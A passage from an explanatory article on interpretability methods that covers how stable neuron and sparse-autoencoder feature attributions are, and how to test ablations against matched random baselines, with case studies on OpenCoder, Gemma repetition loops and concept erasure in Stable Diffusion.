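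The theorem is also slightly stronger than this argument supports. It states that a certified decision stays the same after the edits, but the argument shows only that the component keeps a majority. Suppose the search includes a neuron unless the data contain one particular picture, which the original dataset lacks. The neuron then gets every vote. With τ = 0.9 and p_del = 0.6, the formula covers one edit. Adding the picture lowers the neuron's share to 0.6, still a majority but below τ, so the method would now abstain.

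In practice, abstaining seems to improve the circuits. Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with those from the same search without certification, using image classifiers and GPT-2 small. On images that differed from the original data, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate with up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2, they needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or higher accuracy. These are the best cases, but they suggest that many of the components that varied between subsamples were not needed.

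### Different units, same subspace

Sometimes the individual units change from run to run, but together they still represent the same thing. The best evidence comes from studies of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space. In these studies, the seed sets the autoencoder's initial weights.

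Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%.

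The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

Yet the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well, so these features were not random directions. Features from different runs can lie in the same subspace without matching individually. Suppose one autoencoder has two features in a plane, at angles of 0° and 120°, and another has features in that plane at 60° and 180°. Both pairs span the same plane, but no feature has a match because the closest ones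 are 60° apart, which is a cosine of 0.5.

To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while features in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, although the researchers note that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

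Agreement between subspaces also has to be compared with chance. The unstable features in GPT-2 filled the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of their spread. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked almost as well on other runs, which is harder to attribute to chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that autoencoders trained with limited computation could appear to have finished learning to reconstruct the activations even though their feature similarity was within 1.5% of the level expected from random dictionaries.

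MLP neurons don't have this ambiguity, because they stay the same once the model is trained. But each neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the model's internal state, so lists that share few neurons can still have similar total effects on that state. To compare two lists from the same layer, a researcher could sum the contributions in each list and calculate the cosine between the totals. The baseline should be random lists of equally active neurons from that layer, since a few very active neurons could make any two totals look alike.

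## Testing whether the named neurons affect the output

A method can consistently name the wrong neurons, as activation contrast did with neuron A in the earlier three-neuron example. It can also name neurons that matter but vary from sample to sample. Suppose 1,000 neurons each push an image generator slightly towards drawing a parachute, and the method lists a different 100 of them for each sample. Two lists share about ten neurons, yet zeroing the neurons on either list removes a tenth of the total push. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the neurons and check how the output changes.

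### Designing the test

A researcher first chooses a list of neurons and an intervention. Zeroing a neuron removes its whole contribution, replacing its activation with an average removes only the part that varies between inputs, and reversing its activation's sign reverses its contribution. She then generates new images from prompts and seeds she didn't use to choose the list, and counts how many still show a parachute.

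The count means little without a comparison, because zeroing any hundred neurons may damage the picture. She therefore repeats the intervention on m random sets, each with the same number of neurons in each layer as the named set. If b of these sets remove the parachute at least as often, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

A test that compares the named neurons with five random sets cannot give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets. The random neurons should also have activations similar to those of the named neurons, since zeroing a neuron that outputs 10 is a bigger change than zeroing one that outputs 0.1.

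Side effects need the same comparison. Let E be the share of images that lose an object. A measure of how specific the effect is to parachutes, with kites as the other concept, is

D = [E(named, parachute) − E(random, parachute)] − [E(named, kite) − E(random, kite)]

If disabling the named neurons removes 60% of parachutes and 50% of kites, while disabling random sets removes 10% of each, D is only 10 percentage points, and most of the damage is not specific to parachutes.

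### OpenCoder: a stable list with an effect

Wilam zeroed the 7,373 neurons named in his profiles for each of 16 Python constructs and measured the model's loss at positions where the construct's grammar fixes the next token. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. He then did the same with 200 random sets of equal size, at three stages of training.

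| Training tokens so far | Median extra loss compared with random sets | 95% interval | Constructs above the random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 nats | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 nats | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

An extra 0.40 nats makes the typical probability of the correct token about a third lower than after zeroing a random set. The largest effect, for Python's "try" statement, was 5.95 nats, which lowers the probability by a factor of about 380.

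The profiles were almost equally stable in all the trained checkpoints, with typical cosines between 0.981 and 0.989, but the effect of zeroing the neurons grew more than sixfold across them. Some of this growth may only reflect that a better model's performance can drop further, but the high agreement at 4.19 billion tokens did not guarantee a large effect.

A few random sets happened to include neurons the model depends on and did far more damage than the rest. Comparing only with the random average could hide these outliers, so Wilam also ranked each construct's named neurons against 320 random sets. At the end of training, the named neurons did more damage than every random set for 8 of the 16 constructs. This is strong evidence for the constructs as a group, but only those 8 pass individually.

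The random sets had the right size, but the paper doesn't mention matching them by layer or activation. Wilam notes that ablation favours neurons with large activations. When he used a single baseline for all positions, the lists included neurons whose activations were large only because of where in the prompt he read them. Zeroing these lists raised the median extra loss from 0.40 to 0.73 nats, so a bigger effect doesn't necessarily mean a better list.

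He also reports no measure of side effects. Many of the for loop's neurons also appear on the lists for other constructs, so zeroing them might make the model worse at Python in general. A researcher could check this by zeroing the neurons for one construct and measuring the loss at the positions of another.

### Gemma 4: useful edits from unstable rankings

The neuron rankings in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* varied so much between loops that the researchers chose their edits by generating complete texts with different candidate edits applied and keeping those that worked best. They zeroed three neurons in E4B and 1,062 in 31B. In E2B, they reversed the sign of one neuron and amplified another. In the 26B model, which sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks called experts, they switched off three of the 3,840 experts.

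They froze these edits before testing them on six new prompts with eight new seeds, with the reasoning mode on and off. Four of the prompts were rewordings of prompts from the search. Loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 generations. For each model, they also tested five random edits with the same layers, operations and number of units. The table gives the number of loops in 48 generations.

| Model and reasoning mode | Unedited | Chosen edit | Average of five random edits | Random edits at least as good |
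|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, on | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 |
| E2B, off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| E4B, on | 9 | 2 | 6.4 | 0 |
| E4B, off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 26B, on | 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 26B, off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 31B, on | 13 | 3 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 31B, off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 |

Random edits reduced the total number of loops from 46 to about 33 on average, which is more than a third of the 34-loop reduction from editing the chosen units. A before-and-after comparison alone would wrongly attribute the whole reduction to the choice of units. The chosen edit left fewer loops than any of the five random edits in E4B, in E2B with reasoning off and in 31B with reasoning on. In 26B, the random edits did slightly better on average, so the results provide no evidence that the three chosen experts affect looping more than randomly chosen ones.

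Even in the favourable settings, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of attribution. The chosen edits were selected by a search over many candidates, while the random edits were tested without any selection. In 31B with reasoning on, the five random edits left between 5 and 11 loops, so picking the best of many random edits would probably have produced a better control. A fairer test would put random candidates through the same search and test the best one on the new prompts.

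All 46 loops in the unedited models came from the four reworded prompts. When the researchers resampled prompts as well as seeds, the estimated reduction in loops was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. Each individual model's interval included zero. The edits reduce loops on prompts like these, but four prompts are too few to show how broadly the result applies.

Testing on new samples mattered most for the result in the paper's title. Reversing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops from the 128 generations used in the search. On new prompts and seeds, the same edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4, stopping five but starting three others.

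The loop counts also did not measure some side effects of the edits. With reasoning on, the two-neuron edit to E2B reduced the number of answers that ended naturally from 44 to 33 out of 48, and the lists contained about 13 fewer distinct items on average. In a separate test of longer outputs on three prompts from the search, the edit to 31B cut loops from 26 to 12 out of 48. But unfinished generations rose from 32 to 38, because the model more often kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens. Three standard benchmarks not used in the search showed no statistically detectable change, but the intervals were wide. E2B's score on one fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from −8.4 to 1.6.

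### CeFlune: random modules also work

Li and colleagues removed six concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by retraining the linear modules that CeFlune selected. As controls, they retrained randomly chosen modules with either the same number of modules or approximately the same number of weights as CeFlune's selection. Each control result is an average over three random draws. The erasure rate is the share of images in which a detector no longer finds the concept. The CLIP score measures how well images match 200 ordinary captions, so a lower score indicates general damage.

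| Modules and intervention | Erasure rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| CeFlune's modules, retrained | 96.83% | 24.57 |
| Random modules, same number, retrained | 67.11% | 25.09 |
| Random modules, similar number of weights, retrained | 74.47% | 25.16 |
| CeFlune's modules, weights set to zero | 87.50% | 21.47 |
| CeFlune's modules, outputs replaced with those for empty text | 83.33% | 17.45 |

Much of the erasure occurs even when the modules are chosen at random. In Li and colleagues' earlier test, the detector found no parachute in 23.5% of the unedited model's images. If the average for all six concepts was similar, random modules achieved about 60% to 70% of the improvement that CeFlune's modules did. Localization still clearly reduced how often the concept remained, from 26% to 33% of images with random modules to about 3% with CeFlune's.

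Retraining is a weak test of what a module did originally. The training loss pushes the model away from the concept, and many modules can probably learn to suppress it whether or not they carried it before. The loss also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues kept the selected modules but dropped one of the four terms in the loss, the erasure rate fell to 71.58%, between the two random results.

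Zeroing modules tests their original role more directly, but Li and colleagues report no results for zeroing random modules. Their CLIP scores show that ordinary images got worse under both alternatives to retraining, so some parachutes may have disappeared because the whole picture degraded. Zeroing random modules and comparing both columns of the table would help separate this general damage from a specific effect on parachutes.

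### Redundancy

A model can have several neurons that do the same job. Suppose an output appears if either neuron A or neuron B is active. When both are active, zeroing only one leaves the output unchanged, while zeroing both removes it. Testing one neuron at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

The loops in E2B may involve redundancy of this kind. Zeroing the three highest-scoring neurons in layer 10 left 4 of the 13 loops, and the researchers suggest that other neurons in the layer took over. Reversing the strongest neuron instead removed all 13, possibly because the reversed neuron counteracted the others. But the three neurons may have supplied only part of the push towards repetition, in which case no other neuron had to take over.

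Redundancy may also affect whether recurring neurons are the best ones to edit. In 31B with reasoning on, zeroing only neurons that ranked highly for both *Firefly* and *The Wire* left 9 to 11 loops, compared with 13 in the unedited model. Zeroing the top 1,000 neurons for *The Wire* alone left 4, and zeroing the combined set of 1,062 left none. The researchers conclude that looking only for shared neurons discards those that sustain the loop on one prompt. However, the shared sets contained just 10, 16 or 33 neurons, which could explain the weaker result. Zeroing only 33 neurons from the list for *The Wire* would test this.

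### Several answers that fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which means that even infinitely many samples would not determine a single circuit. Their two circuits for the year task shared few connections but had nearly equal error rates. The researchers caution that such differences are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because limited data and approximation errors can also produce them.

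Researchers can test whether a set of neurons is sufficient or necessary for a concept, and the two tests can give different answers. A set is sufficient if the model still produces the concept when only that set works normally, and necessary if the concept disappears when the set is removed. Two sets with no neurons in common can each be sufficient, and then neither is necessary. If both sets are sufficient for producing parachutes, calling one of them "the parachute neurons" would be arbitrary, even if the researcher used many images to find it.

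As more samples are drawn from one population of prompts, a scoring method's average scores stabilize, and so does its list of neurons unless some are tied at the cut-off. Two methods can still produce different lists, and more samples can't resolve that disagreement. If both lists pass the same test on new samples, the choice between them depends on the method rather than the data.

### Where a behaviour appears and where an edit works

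Attribution may find where an output appears, but an edit may work better elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues described this gap in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of how to change facts in language models. The Gemma study cites their finding and reports a similar gap in E2B.

During one loop over the names of constellations, the model gave the start of "Scorpius" a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the MLP block in layer 13 lowered this to 0.017, and zeroing the one in layer 15 lowered it to 0.002. Zeroing individual neurons in layer 15 gave a worse result than leaving the model alone, because the model settled on another constellation. The successful edit reversed a neuron in layer 10, even though zeroing the same neuron had changed the probability by less than 0.0001.

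The researchers suggest that the neuron gives a small push at each token, which adds up over hundreds of tokens until the model enters the loop. But the token's probability was so close to 1 that even a fairly large effect could barely change it. A fall from 0.99997 to 0.99987 is only 0.0001, yet it cuts the token's odds by a factor of more than four. Measuring the odds before the loop begins would show whether the push is small.

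The random edits don't test the choice of layer, because they were made in the same layers as the chosen edit. The evidence that layer 10 works better than layers 13 to 15 comes from the search itself, which covered 13 layers using only 13 loops, so one layer could have done best by chance. Testing the best edit from each layer on new prompts, along with random edits in every layer, would show whether the difference is real.

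### Telling these explanations from noise

Suppose two samples of parachute images produce two different lists of neurons. The researcher sets aside the neurons that appear on both lists, then calls those found only on the first list A and those found only on the second B. On a third set of images, she zeroes A alone, B alone, and both together. For each test, she also zeroes a matched set of random neurons for comparison.

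| Explanation | Zeroing A or B alone | Zeroing both |
|---|---|---|
| Noise put A and B on the lists | about the same as a random set | about the same as a random set of the combined size |
| Many neurons each contribute a little | a small effect from each | about the sum of the two effects |
| A and B back each other up | little or no effect | much more than the sum |

The pattern is clear only if the measure has room to change. If zeroing A alone removes 90% of parachutes, zeroing B as well can remove only the remaining 10%, so she should also try smaller groups of neurons or record a continuous measure. A and B may also both have backups elsewhere in the model, in which case zeroing both will do little. A null result therefore rules out a large effect of that intervention, but the neurons may still play some role.

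A researcher can check for non-identifiability by adding samples until each scoring method produces a stable list of neurons, then testing whether each list alone is sufficient to produce the concept. If the lists differ only because of noise, they should become more alike as the number of samples grows. If they stay different and work equally well, more than one set of neurons adequately describes the concept.

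The table below shows what a researcher can claim from the two kinds of evidence together. A list counts as effective if, on new samples, changing its neurons affects the concept more than changing matched random sets does and doesn't damage other concepts to a similar degree.

| | Effective | Not shown to be effective |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | These neurons contribute to the concept for the kinds of prompt tested. Other neurons may contribute too. | These neurons respond reliably to the concept or to something that accompanies it. Their influence on the output is unproven. |
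| Unstable | This edit changes the output. Other lists may work as well, so the result does not identify the neurons for the concept. | The list supports no claim about particular neurons. Better scores, more samples or a test for backups may change that. |
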